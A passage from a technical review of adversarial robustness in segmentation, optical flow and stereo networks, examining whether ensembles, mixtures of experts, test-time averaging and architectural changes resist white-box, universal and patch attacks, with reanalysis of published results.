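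Even if the favourable formula applied to segmentation, the gain would be modest. In a linear model, halving the gradient doubles the attack budget needed to do the same damage. The adversarially trained UPerNet tolerates 24 to 32 times the budget that its ordinary version does. Matching a factor of 24 through averaging alone would take 24², or 576, uncorrelated tasks. Real tasks on the same image are probably correlated, because the edge of a car matters for its label, depth and motion.

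A smaller gradient can also make a network look more robust than it is. PGD under the ℓ∞ norm uses only the sign of each derivative, so a uniformly smaller gradient does not slow it down, but an attack that multiplies the gradient by a fixed learning rate may need more iterations. The gradient at the original image describes the loss only near that image, so a one-step attack would miss a loss that is flat there but steep a little further away.

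### Pretraining the backbone without labels

Most backbones first learn to classify images with human-made labels. Self-supervised pretraining replaces the labels with a task built from the images. BEiT, for example, hides parts of an image and trains a transformer to predict what belongs there. Features learned this way might depend less on small details that happen to predict a label, and so be harder to manipulate.

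*SemSegBench & DetecBench* includes two UPerNets with BEiT backbones, one base-sized and one large, both trained for segmentation on ADE20K. It does not include the same backbones pretrained with labels, so its results cannot separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of design and size. It also does not name the BEiT networks among those it describes as partly robust under ℓ2 attacks. The DINO in its detection results is a detector that shares its name with a self-supervised training method, so it provides no evidence about the effect of self-supervised pretraining.

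Models pretrained on a very large scale can still be attacked successfully. Agnihotri and colleagues optimized perturbations against DeepLabV3 for 100 iterations, then applied them to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects without naming their classes. On the few randomly chosen images they show, the CosPGD perturbations damaged SAM's masks, but the SegPGD perturbations did not. They gave no overall score, partly because SAM's masks are often finer than the reference masks and have no class labels. Neither attack used information about SAM, so SegPGD's failure to damage the masks is weak evidence of how SAM would perform under a white-box attack.

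## Do ensembles and mixtures of experts resist better than one network?

Combining ordinarily trained segmentation networks raises their scores under attack by a few points at most, far too little to make the output useful. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner, 2024) reports the most detailed test. A ten-step attack reduced the mIoU of a single DeepLabv3+ to 1.04% and that of the best combination of two networks it tested to 2.78%.

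An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks by a fixed rule, usually the mean. A mixture of experts uses a gate, a small learned network that computes the weight of each expert's output from the input. Both may resist attacks better than one network because networks with different designs or training data have different weaknesses. A perturbation that makes one network label a pedestrian as road may not affect two others, whose outputs can then outweigh the wrong one.

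A white-box attacker can attack the combination as a whole, because the mean of several differentiable networks, or a sum weighted by a differentiable gate, is itself a differentiable network. The attacker can run PGD on the combined loss to search for a perturbation that misleads every member at once. Combining networks therefore helps only if these shared perturbations do less damage than perturbations made for a single network.

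### A first-order estimate

A rough calculation shows how large the benefit could be. Let $g_m$ be the gradient of network $m$'s loss with respect to the colour values of the image. If the loss is linear near the image, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ can raise it by at most $\varepsilon\lVert g_m\rVert_1$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. Treat the loss of an ensemble of $M$ networks as the average of its members' losses, with gradient $\bar g$. If the members' gradients are independent, average to zero and have the same typical size, they partly cancel, as in the argument for multi-task networks, and each entry of $\bar g$ is about $1/\sqrt M$ as large as an entry of $g_m$. The attacker can then achieve

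$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\delta^{\top}\bar g=\varepsilon\lVert\bar g\rVert_1\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt M}\,\lVert g_m\rVert_1 .$$

A budget of 8/255 against four such networks acts like 4/255 against one.

Reducing the effect of an 8/255 attack to that of a 0.5/255 attack, a factor of 16, takes an ensemble of 16² = 256 networks. That would not be enough, because an ordinary PSPNet keeps only 4.3% pixel accuracy on PASCAL VOC at 0.5/255. Reducing the effect to that of a 0.25/255 attack, where the same network keeps 32.4%, would take 1,024 networks, all of which would have to process every image.

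The estimate also explains why an ensemble looks stronger when the attacker targets only one member. A perturbation computed on one member raises that member's loss by the full amount and, under the same assumptions, leaves the others' losses unchanged on average. The mean loss then rises by $1/M$ of the full amount, compared with $1/\sqrt M$ when the attacker uses the combined gradient. With 16 networks, the combined gradient raises the mean loss four times as much.

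The main assumption of this calculation, that the networks' gradients are independent, is wrong for real networks. They learn from similar images and labels, often start from the same pretrained backbone, and come to rely on many of the same image features. In the transfer tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, perturbations made for either DeepLabV3 or PSPNet reduced the other's mIoU to almost zero. If the two networks' gradients were independent, a perturbation made for one would affect the other no more than random noise does.

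Correlation puts a ceiling on the benefit. If every pair of gradients has a correlation of $\rho$, the factor $1/\sqrt M$ becomes

$$\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}} ,$$

which never falls below $\sqrt\rho$, however many networks take part. With a correlation of just 0.1, an ensemble of 256 networks would shrink the attack's effect by a factor of 3.1 instead of 16, so 8/255 would act like 2.6/255. A factor of 16 is out of reach for any number of networks unless the correlation is below 0.004. An iterative attack also recomputes the gradient as it moves, so it can reach regions where the members' weaknesses coincide even if their gradients at the original image do not.

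### Votes and diversity

Majority voting looks more promising in theory. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies ensembles drawn from a Rashomon set, a collection of models that fit the same data about equally well. If the members fail independently on an attacked input, the chance that the majority is wrong falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. For example, if each member fails 30% of the time, a vote of three fails 21.6% of the time and a vote of eleven fails 7.8% of the time.

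However, voting reduces the failure rate only if each member is right more than half the time. If each member independently fails 90% of the time, a vote of three fails 97.2% of the time. Ordinary segmentation networks under a white-box attack at 8/255 fail at nearly every pixel, so few of their votes would be correct. Independence is also hard to justify when the attacker has optimised the input against all the members together. The same work gives similar bounds for correlated members, but its conclusion still requires models diverse enough to be decorrelated.

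Diversity has therefore become a design goal. Pavlitska and colleagues trace the link between diversity and adversarial robustness to Pang and colleagues, who in 2019 trained ensembles of classifiers to disagree. Heidemann and colleagues later compared several measures of diversity and found that two correlated strongly with robustness: the cosine similarity of the members' outputs and the double fault measure, which is the share of inputs that two members both get wrong.

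Accurate networks can't disagree much on clean images, since two that each label 95% of the pixels correctly can differ on at most 10% of them. Even if their mistakes on clean images don't overlap, the same small perturbation can make both fail. Double faults (pixels that both networks mislabel) on attacked images are therefore a more relevant measure than disagreement on clean images, provided the attacker computes the perturbation on both networks.

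Experiments on classifiers show that an ensemble's robustness depends on the attacker's choice of gradient and attack method. Strauss and colleagues tested ensembles of ten small classifiers in 2017 and found all of them more robust than single networks. They computed attacks from either the average gradient or one member's gradient. The average gradient did more damage with the one-step FGSM, as the first-order estimate predicts, but a single member's gradient did more with an iterative attack. The iterative result would be impossible if the gradients were independent and the attack well optimised, so either the members shared most of their weaknesses or the attack on the average had not yet found the best perturbation.

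### Two experts and a gate

Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner tested whether a learned gate makes a combination of networks harder to attack. They divided A2D2, a dataset of road scenes with 38 classes, into urban and highway images. Each half has 6,132 training images, 876 validation images and 1,421 test images. They trained one expert on the urban half, the other on the highway half, and a baseline network of the same design on both.

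The gate consists of one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers. It takes the features both experts extract from the image and outputs weights that add up to 1. A simple gate gives each expert one weight for the whole output, while a classwise gate gives each expert one for each class, so it could give more weight to the urban expert for pedestrians and to the highway expert for lane markings. Pavlitska and colleagues tested each gate with and without an extra convolutional layer after the weighted sum, which makes four mixtures. They compared these with two ungated ensembles, which take either the mean or the maximum of the experts' class probabilities.

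All attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 colour steps. They included FGSM and a ten-iteration PGD attack that used the Adam optimiser and the ordinary training loss. A universal version of PGD computed a single pattern from the training and validation images and applied it to every test image. The table shows the mIoU of DeepLabv3+ on the combined test set, in percent.

| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Universal PGD |
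|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.44 | 8.27 | 1.04 | 3.60 |
| Urban expert | 42.51 | 7.90 | 1.10 | 4.70 |
| Highway expert | 20.47 | 6.78 | 0.80 | 3.70 |
| Ensemble, mean | 34.23 | 7.36 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, maximum | 40.79 | 8.26 | 0.83 | 1.70 |
| Mixture, simple gate | 42.85 | 7.83 | 1.20 | 3.30 |
| Mixture, simple gate and extra layer | 43.43 | 10.04 | 1.73 | 3.40 |
| Mixture, classwise gate | 44.35 | 9.38 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
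| Mixture, classwise gate and extra layer | 44.26 | 13.01 | 2.78 | 1.10 |

The mixture with a classwise gate and an extra layer scores best under both attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image. Its PGD score is more than twice the baseline's, but both scores are close to zero. If the average covers all 38 classes, a model that gave every pixel the same label could score up to 2.63% (1/38), only slightly less than the mixture's 2.78%.

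The first-order estimate predicts this kind of failure. Using two networks with independent gradients would make a budget of 0.05 act like 0.035, or about 9/255. That is still 18 times the budget of half a colour step (0.5/255) that leaves an ordinary PSPNet with almost no accuracy.

Under the universal perturbation, by contrast, the baseline scores higher than every mixture. It keeps 3.60%, while the mixture that did best under PGD keeps 1.10%, the lowest of the nine scores under this attack. This may be because a fixed pattern can push the gate towards the wrong expert on every image, but Pavlitska and colleagues do not report how the gate's weights change under attack.

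The universal result also casts doubt on the mixture's lead under PGD. An attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each image can always choose the universal one, so a well-optimised attack on individual images should do at least as much damage. This holds for the baseline, which scores 1.04% under PGD and 3.60% under the universal perturbation. But the best mixture scores 2.78% under PGD and only 1.10% under the universal perturbation, with the same budget. PGD evidently fell short of the worst case for the mixture, whose worst-case score is at most about 1.10%, almost the same as the baseline's score under PGD.

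This is unsurprising given the attack settings. Pavlitska and colleagues ran ten iterations, while evaluators of segmentation models now commonly run 300. The attack also used the plain training loss, so much of each step went to pixels that were already wrong. A gate and an extra layer may slow such an attack without removing the harmful perturbations.

### Relative drops and absolute scores

Pavlitska and colleagues judge robustness partly by the relative drop, the percentage of its clean mIoU that a model loses under attack. This measure favours models with low clean mIoU. Under FGSM, the highway expert has the smallest relative drop of all nine DeepLabv3+ models (66.9%) but also the lowest remaining mIoU (6.78%). Its clean mIoU is only 20.47% because half of the test images show urban scenes, which were absent from its training data. The baseline loses 79.0% of its clean mIoU but still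 segments better under attack than the highway expert.

They conclude that mixtures lose less accuracy than ensembles in most cases. Their experiments compared four mixtures with the better of two ensembles, across two network designs and three attacks, for 24 comparisons in total. The mixture had the smaller relative drop in 8 of the 24 and the higher absolute mIoU in 13, including 11 of the 16 comparisons under attacks on individual images. The claim therefore depends on the measure, and the differences are often fractions of a point.

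The mixtures showed even less of an advantage with the second network design in the study, the Full-Resolution Residual Network (FRRN). Under PGD, the FRRN baseline fell from 50.32% to 0.35%, and the best mixture fell from 50.00% to 0.75%. The extra layer helped DeepLabv3+ but lowered the PGD scores of both FRRN mixtures that used it. Under the universal perturbation, the baseline scored 6.04%, higher than any of the four mixtures.

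It is also unclear whether the gate causes the remaining differences. The ensembles include a highway expert that performs badly on urban scenes, and the mean rule always gives it half the weight. A fairer comparison would use two networks both trained on the full dataset. A mixture also has about twice as many parameters as the baseline, and the study includes no single network of that size. Pavlitska and colleagues report one value for each model, without the variation between training runs. The urban expert beats the baseline on clean images despite training on half as much data, so results may vary substantially between runs.

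The transfer tests apply a universal perturbation computed on one model to the others. Perturbations from the highway expert did the least damage, and those from the urban expert did more damage than those from the baseline. Mixtures with the extra layer resisted better than mixtures without it. These tests are useful evidence about an attacker who cannot access the mixture's weights, but they don't change the white-box results.

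*A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) nevertheless states the finding more strongly, describing mixtures for traffic scenes as "maintaining relatively high accuracy" under attacks on individual images, universal attacks and transfer attacks. Scores between 0.4% and 2.78% under PGD do not support that description.

Later work has moved the experts inside the network. In a sparse mixture layer, a gate sends each input to only a few of several parallel blocks, so the network gains parameters without a matching increase in computation. *Design and Behavior of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Layers in CNN-based Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2026) routes separate patches of a street scene to different convolutional experts and studies how the experts specialise. *Robust Experts* (2025) puts such layers in a ResNet-18 classifier, with four experts per layer and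 two active for each input, but combines them with adversarial training. *Divided We Fall* (2025), another mixture-of-experts defence, also uses adversarial training, so the results of these two defences are weak evidence about mixtures of ordinarily trained networks.

### Redundant networks that keep changing

A defender can also let one member of the ensemble keep changing during use, with the aim of making it harder to target. In *On the Robustness of Redundant Teacher-Student Frameworks for Semantic Segmentation*, Bär, Hüger and colleagues (2019) combine a fixed teacher, a fixed student and a second student that continues to learn while the system is in use. This second student has an inverse feature matching loss, which pushes its internal features away from those of another network so that the two share fewer weaknesses. Ordinary feature matching, by contrast, trains a student to reproduce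 its teacher's features.

The method raised the share of clean mIoU retained under attack on Cityscapes from about 35% to about 80%. However, the perturbations came from the fixed student, so this was a transfer attack on the adapting one. The result shows that the inverse loss reduces the overlap between the two students' weaknesses, but not how the adapting student performs when the attacker has its current weights.

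A year later, Bär, Klingner and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Semantic Segmentation by Redundant Networks With a Layer-Specific Loss Contribution*, added a majority vote to detect and correct errors. Under the strongest attacks they tested, the system kept an mIoU of about 50%, while an attacked network alone kept 1% to 2%. On clean images, the system scored about 75.7%. These scores are much better than those of the two-expert mixtures, but the attacker was also more restricted. The vote nearly always matched the best network that was not under attack, so the result requires at least one such network.

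A stronger attacker would target several networks together. In a plain vote of three, any two networks that agree decide the pixel. If a perturbation makes the fixed teacher and the fixed student predict the same wrong label, that label wins whatever the adapting student predicts, so the attacker does not need the adapting student's weights. Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021), in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, acknowledge that the approach assumes an attacker who struggles to keep up with a constantly changing student.

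The same networks can also help detect attacks, because a perturbation that fools only one of them makes their outputs disagree. A car could then slow down or rely on another sensor, even if it can't recover the correct segmentation. Halmosi and colleagues consider such detectors useful in practice but not a hard defence, since an attacker can construct inputs that mislead several models at once. If a perturbation made all three networks predict the same false road, their outputs would agree and the attack would go undetected.

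Disagreement within an ensemble can also mark pixels as uncertain. *Efficient Ensemble Model Generation for Uncertainty Estimation with Bayesian Approximation in Segmentation* (2020) attacked street scenes with FGSM at a budget of 0.003, less than one colour step. It then discarded up to 20% of the pixels, starting with the most uncertain, and computed the mIoU of the rest. The paper suggests that its method could be robust to adversarial examples, but results against a one-step attack are weak evidence for that. Discarding difficult pixels also tends to raise the score on clean images, so a higher mIoU after rejection doesn't by itself show that the method resists the attack.

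### A self-ensemble that failed under a stronger attack

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built an ensemble from a single classifier, using different resolutions of an image and different layers of the network. They claimed that, without adversarial training, it reached 72% accuracy under attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

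Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier receives four versions of each image at once, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, with the smaller ones enlarged back to 32. Each version also gets random noise, a small random shift and slight changes in contrast and colour. Additional outputs predict the class from the features of several intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had observed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, many intermediate layers still carry features of a dog.

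They did not average these predictions, because one predictor with a large wrong logit can dominate the mean. Suppose two predictors give "dog" a logit of 2 and "car" a logit of 0, while a third, under attack, gives "dog" 0 and "car" 10. The means are 1.3 for "dog" and 3.3 for "car", so attacking one of the three predictors is enough to change the combined prediction to "car".

Their replacement, CrossMax, first subtracts each predictor's highest logit from all its logits. The two unaffected predictors now give 0 for dog and −2 for car, and the attacked one gives −10 and 0. The method then subtracts the highest value for each class, which changes nothing here because both are 0. Finally, it takes the median for each class, which is 0 for dog and −2 for car, so the correct class has the highest score. Some versions use the third-highest value or similar instead of the median.

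With ten separately trained ResNet-18 classifiers, CrossMax was 17 times as accurate as standard ensembling on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 6/255. Both were tested against two attacks from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks on classifiers. This result seemed to show that the rule for combining networks matters as much as the networks themselves.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the self-ensemble with the published code and attacked it again. Two checks suggested that the original attack was too weak. First, plots of the loss around an image showed sharp spikes, caused mainly by the random changes to the input, which made the gradient a poor guide. Second, when they retrained the model's last layer so that every input had an adversarial example nearby, the original attack found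 one only 60% of the time.

They then built a stronger attack step by step. The table gives the remaining accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255, in percent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy that uses the mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random inputs | 27.5 | 19.5 |
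| The same, with more computation and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best result from this attack and a similar one | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain mean made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. The attacker computes the perturbation on a copy of the model that uses the mean, which is easier to attack, and applies it to the real model. These perturbations worked better than ones computed on the real model, so CrossMax had mostly made harmful perturbations harder to find rather than removed them, an instance of gradient masking. The ten-network result used the same kind of rule and attacks from the same collection, so it may also reflect gradient masking.

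In the first version of the re-evaluation, each stage of the attack mistakenly measured the budget from the previous stage's result, which let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort discovered the bug, and the numbers in the table come from the corrected version. In that version, the self-ensemble keeps a little real robustness, but far less than originally claimed.

Both studies used small photographs with a single label each, so they provide only indirect evidence about dense prediction. But the design resembles the multiscale Deeplab v2, which also lost most of its advantage under an iterative attack.

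### Averaging shifted copies of an image

Test-time ensembles are the simplest way to protect an existing dense prediction model because they need no additional training. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) describes one that runs five randomly altered copies of a scan through the same network. The alterations are shifts of up to 4 pixels, slight rescaling, blur, noise and changes in brightness. A majority vote gives a provisional outline of the nodule, and each prediction then counts more at pixels where it agrees with the vote. If the perturbation still causes the same error in all five copies, the predictions agree on the wrong outline and the weighting reinforces it.

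The ultrasound study measures such defences by their recovery rate, the share of the attack's damage that a defence undoes:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{defended score}-\text{attacked score}}{\text{clean score}-\text{attacked score}} .$$

If an attack lowers a score from 80% to 40% and the defence brings it back to 60%, the recovery rate is 50%.

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, claim to recover up to 71.9% of the loss on stereo matching and 29.2% on optical flow. Stochastic resonance is a technique from signal processing that adds small disturbances to a signal and averages the results, which can reveal details too fine for the measuring device. Lao and colleagues shift the image by a few whole pixels, extract the network's internal features, shift the features back and average them:

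$$\hat\phi(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i^{-1}\big(\phi(g_i(x))\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is the feature extractor, $g_i$ is a shift and $g_i^{-1}$ undoes it. Shifts of up to $d$ pixels in each direction give $(2d+1)^2$ copies, so $d=2$ gives 25. Undoing the shifts lines real objects up again. A finely tuned perturbation may not have the same effect in every copy, because the network samples the image on a coarser grid and each shift changes which pixels are grouped together. The realignment matters for stereo because a shift left in the features could change the apparent disparity.

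The table shows results for PSMNet, a stereo network, under an iterative attack. A pixel counts as wrong if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels or 5% of the true value.

| Budget | Mean error in pixels, undefended | Mean error, 25 copies | Wrong pixels, undefended | Wrong pixels, 25 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 6.83 | 3.76 | 39.2% | 28.4% |
| 0.005 | 63.97 | 17.98 | 85.3% | 71.1% |
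| 0.01 | 131.66 | 44.77 | 98.6% | 89.2% |
| 0.02 | 161.70 | 77.59 | 99.99% | 96.1% |

The 71.9% comes from the second row, where the mean error falls from 63.97 to 17.98 pixels. This is a reduction in total error; a recovery rate would subtract the error on clean images first and be slightly higher. A more serious problem is that a few very large errors can dominate a mean. The share of wrong pixels falls only from 85.3% to 71.1%, so the defence greatly reduces the mean error but leaves most of the disparity map wrong.

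At a budget of 0.02, the defended network has a mean error of 77.59 pixels, which lies between the undefended errors at 0.005 and 0.01. Averaging 25 copies therefore means an attacker needs two to four times the budget to cause the same error. If the copies' gradients were independent, the factor would be five even against an attacker who used the combined gradient, but all 25 copies pass through the same network. Simple smoothing of the features, which Lao and colleagues tested for comparison, made almost no difference at 0.005.

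For optical flow, the method was applied to the feature extractor of RAFT and tested on videos from the DAVIS dataset. The attack ran for ten iterations with a budget of 10/256 and changed only the first of the two frames. Averaging the features reduced the end-point error more than averaging the final flow fields did, and using more shifts reduced it further.

Lao and colleagues report an attack through the defence only for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, not for these stereo and flow models. The attacker had access to every shifted copy and its gradients. Without stochastic resonance, one ResNet-18 kept 45.9% accuracy under the worst of several attacks at 8/255. Stochastic resonance raised this to 53.7% when the attacker ignored the defence and to 51.0% when the attacker computed gradients through it. Attacking through the defence thus removed about a third of the gain, but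 creating the adversarial examples with 100-step PGD took eight times as long.

The remaining five points are encouraging for adversarially trained classifiers, but they don't apply to an ordinary stereo network, which has no robustness for averaging to add to. The average over 25 known shifts is differentiable, so an attacker could optimise a perturbation for all of them at once. Until someone runs that attack on PSMNet and RAFT, the 71.9% and 29.2% measure protection only against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

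## Do optical flow, stereo, depth and restoration models fare any better?

Without adversarial training, flow, stereo and restoration networks also fail under white-box attacks. An attacker who can compute a new perturbation for each pair of frames can make the flow network RAFT predict almost no motion on a busy road. Flow networks are more robust to weaker attackers who can only place a patch in the scene or who must use the same perturbation on every image.

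### Error, change and distance to a target

Errors in a flow vector or a restored colour are a matter of degree, so the evaluator has to measure how far the prediction under attack is from the ground truth, from the network's prediction on clean images, or from the attacker's target.

Suppose a car moves 10 pixels to the right, the network predicts 8, and the attacker wants it to predict 0. If an attack lowers the prediction to 2, the error grows from 2 pixels to 8. The prediction has moved by 6 pixels and is 2 pixels from the target. If a different attack raises the prediction to 12, the error is still 2 pixels, even though the prediction has moved 4 pixels away from the target. An evaluator who looked only at the error would conclude that this second attack had no effect.

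Schmalfuss and colleagues measure a network's robustness by how little the flow moves from the clean prediction, and an attack's strength by how close the flow comes to the target at a fixed budget. The two distances can rank attacks in opposite orders. In one test on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, the attacker tried to reverse every motion vector that RAFT predicted. These vectors had an average length of 32.37 pixels, so the clean prediction was about 65 pixels from the target. An attack that minimised the end-point error ended 18.84 pixels from the target. Another attack used cosine similarity, a loss from earlier flow attacks, and ended 129.44 pixels away, about twice the starting distance. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so nothing prevented the vectors from growing far too long. Yet this attack moved the prediction by 81.35 pixels, the largest change in the comparison.

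### Why a striped patch fools some flow networks

In 2019, Ranjan and colleagues showed that a small colourful disc in both frames could disrupt optical flow estimates far outside the disc. A printed copy placed in a real scene also disrupted the estimates. They suspected that the vulnerability came from the encoder-decoder design, in which a network shrinks its features and then enlarges them.

Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, found a counterexample. FlowNetC and FlowNetS are closely related encoder-decoder networks. An optimised patch covering 2.1% of the image, in the worst position, raised FlowNetC's end-point error from 11.50 to 52.66 pixels but FlowNetS's only from 14.33 to 17.35. (The original evaluation had made FlowNetC look even worse, with an error of 94.51 pixels, because it scaled the input colours differently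 from the network's training.)

FlowNetC, unlike FlowNetS, has a correlation layer, which compares the features at a point in the first frame with those at many candidate points in the second. A high score marks a likely match. To test the layer's role, Schrodi and colleagues ran FlowNetC with a harmless patch of random noise and saved its features. They then attacked the network and replaced the features at one stage with the saved ones. Replacing the correlation layer's output lowered the error from 25.95 to 12.67 pixels. Replacing the features that bypass the layer did not help, leaving an error of 28.36 pixels.

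The patches contain repeating patterns, which are hard to match. If stripes repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 0, 4 and 8 pixels all match equally well unless the network's window includes the end of the stripes. This is a version of the aperture problem, a long-known difficulty in motion estimation. Each feature entering FlowNetC's correlation layer covers 31 by 31 pixels, an area that can lie entirely inside a patch 102 pixels wide. Larger windows also include some of the surroundings.

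If this explanation is right, an attacker shouldn't need the network's gradients. Schrodi and colleagues drew a disc of black and white stripes by hand and moved it across the image. The table shows the end-point errors in pixels for a disc 102 pixels wide.

| Network | Window width | No patch | Median position | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 31 | 11.50 | 23.41 | 46.12 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 103 | 9.95 | 9.60 | 13.08 |
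| PWC-Net | 631 | 12.55 | 12.02 | 16.87 |
| RAFT | 106 | 5.86 | 5.49 | 8.69 |
| RAFT with FlowNetC's encoder | 31 | 6.33 | 7.03 | 19.12 |

Some errors fall slightly when the patch appears, because the evaluation sets the true motion under the patch to zero and the networks predict this correctly.

Robust FlowNetC has more layers before the correlation layer, which widens its window. It also uses RAFT's training procedure, so the comparison with FlowNetC doesn't isolate the architecture. The last row is better evidence because Schrodi and colleagues kept RAFT's training strategy while giving it FlowNetC's narrow encoder and removing a second encoder that supplies context. Its error without a patch hardly changed, but its worst-case error more than doubled. Either change alone raised the worst-case error only to between 10 and 11 pixels, so both contributed.

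Against FlowNet2, a network built by stacking several FlowNets, the hand-drawn disc caused a worst-case error of 21.63 pixels, compared with 12.40 for an optimised patch of the same size. The optimiser could in principle have found the disc's striped pattern but did not, so the errors measured with optimised patches are lower limits on the damage a patch can do.

Widening the window is a purely architectural fix, and most modern flow networks already use a wide window. It removes a specific ambiguity in matching, which is a narrower result than robustness to small changes across the whole image.

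### Erasing motion with a whole-image attack

Schrodi and colleagues attacked Robust FlowNetC, PWC-Net and RAFT with an iterative version of FGSM that could change every pixel of both frames. They used ℓ∞ budgets from 0.002 to 0.02, or about half a colour step to five steps. The attacks badly distorted the output of all three networks, including Robust FlowNetC, which they had redesigned to resist patches. Targeted attacks could make a network output the flow field of an unrelated scene, or one in the shape of the number 42.

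Schmalfuss and colleagues considered this type of attack too weak for measuring robustness. It divides the budget into a fixed number of equal steps, so that the total can't exceed the limit. With ten steps, a colour value can reach the edge of its range only if all ten go in the same direction, which leaves none for corrections.

Their alternative, the Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack (PCFA), solves

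$$\min_{\delta_1,\delta_2}\ \text{EPE}(\check f,f^{\,t})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert(\delta_1,\delta_2)\rVert_2\le\varepsilon_2\sqrt{2IC},$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the perturbations of the two frames, $\check f$ is the attacked flow and $f^{\,t}$ is the target. Each frame has $I$ pixels with $C$ colour channels, so the pair contains $2IC$ colour values. The bound $\varepsilon_2$ therefore limits the root-mean-square change per value. At 0.005, this is about 1.3 steps on the 8-bit scale, although some values may change by more if others change by less.

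PCFA replaces the bound with a penalty that is zero within the bound and grows beyond it. It then runs L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses past gradients to estimate how the loss curves. To keep colours valid, it optimises a variable $w$ and sets each colour to $\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1. This worked better than clipping invalid colours.

When the target was zero motion, PCFA reduced the average length of RAFT's flow vectors on KITTI from 32.37 to 3.54 pixels at $\varepsilon_2=0.005$, a drop of about 89%, with image changes too small to see easily. PCFA brought the flow closer to zero than the iterative FGSM attack did on all five networks and at every perturbation size. At large sizes, however, both attacks moved the flow about equally far from the clean prediction, so FGSM disrupted the flow about as much but controlled it less well.

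CosPGD, the attack that weights each pixel's loss by how closely the prediction matches the target, also brings RAFT's predicted flow close to zero. Agnihotri and colleagues compared it with PGD on KITTI with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. All distances are in pixels.

| Iterations | PGD, distance to zero | CosPGD, distance to zero | PGD, change from clean | CosPGD, change from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
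| 3 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 23.4 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 24.6 | 25.8 |
| 40 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 25.0 | 27.4 |

CosPGD and PGD perform almost equally well after five iterations, but CosPGD does better after that. On the version of Sintel (a dataset made from an animated film) without added effects such as blur, CosPGD was 1.6 pixels from zero after 40 iterations and PGD was 2.8 pixels away.

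CosPGD's advantage depends on the attack's goal and optimiser. In untargeted attacks on RAFT, CosPGD and PGD caused nearly the same end-point error. PGD left a larger share of pixels with an error above 3 pixels or 5% of the true motion, making it the stronger attack by that measure. Agnihotri and colleagues interpret CosPGD's lower share to mean that it spreads moderate changes over more of the image. With PCFA's ℓ2 bound, targets and colour constraint, CosPGD performed about as well as PCFA on four networks, even though PCFA does not weight pixels.

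PCFA's result also suggests that 40 steps of CosPGD do not produce the worst case. PCFA brought RAFT's predicted flow closer to zero than CosPGD did, with a root-mean-square change of only 0.005, while CosPGD's budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to 0.031 at every value. This comparison is only indirect because the two experiments used different KITTI images and differently trained versions of RAFT.

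### Attackers who can't see the frames

Universal perturbations are much weaker against flow networks. Schrodi and colleagues found that these perturbations caused no severe drop in accuracy at small ℓ∞ budgets, and caused large errors only when they were made much stronger. They concluded that flow networks are robust as long as the attacker has no access to the image stream.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because they computed the patterns with the same kind of five-step FGSM attack. Using PCFA, Schmalfuss and colleagues found universal patterns that changed the predictions of five networks by 2.25 to 3.81 pixels on unseen KITTI images at $\varepsilon_2=0.005$. Optimised patches changed them by only 0.76 to 1.38 pixels. These changes are small compared with RAFT's average flow vector, which is 32 pixels long, but they're comparable to its ordinary errors.

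Some universal patterns also work without access to the target network. A pattern computed on SPyNet, an older network that analyses the image at several resolutions, shifted every network's output by 1.87 to 2.69 pixels. The pattern computed on RAFT strongly affected only RAFT and its close relative GMA. An attacker who knows a network's design family therefore has a substantial advantage.

In 2020, Anand and colleagues proposed another defence, which finds the patch, removes it and fills the hole before the frames reach the flow network. In a 2024 paper, Scheurer and colleagues attacked such detection defences and called them "an empty promise" in the title.

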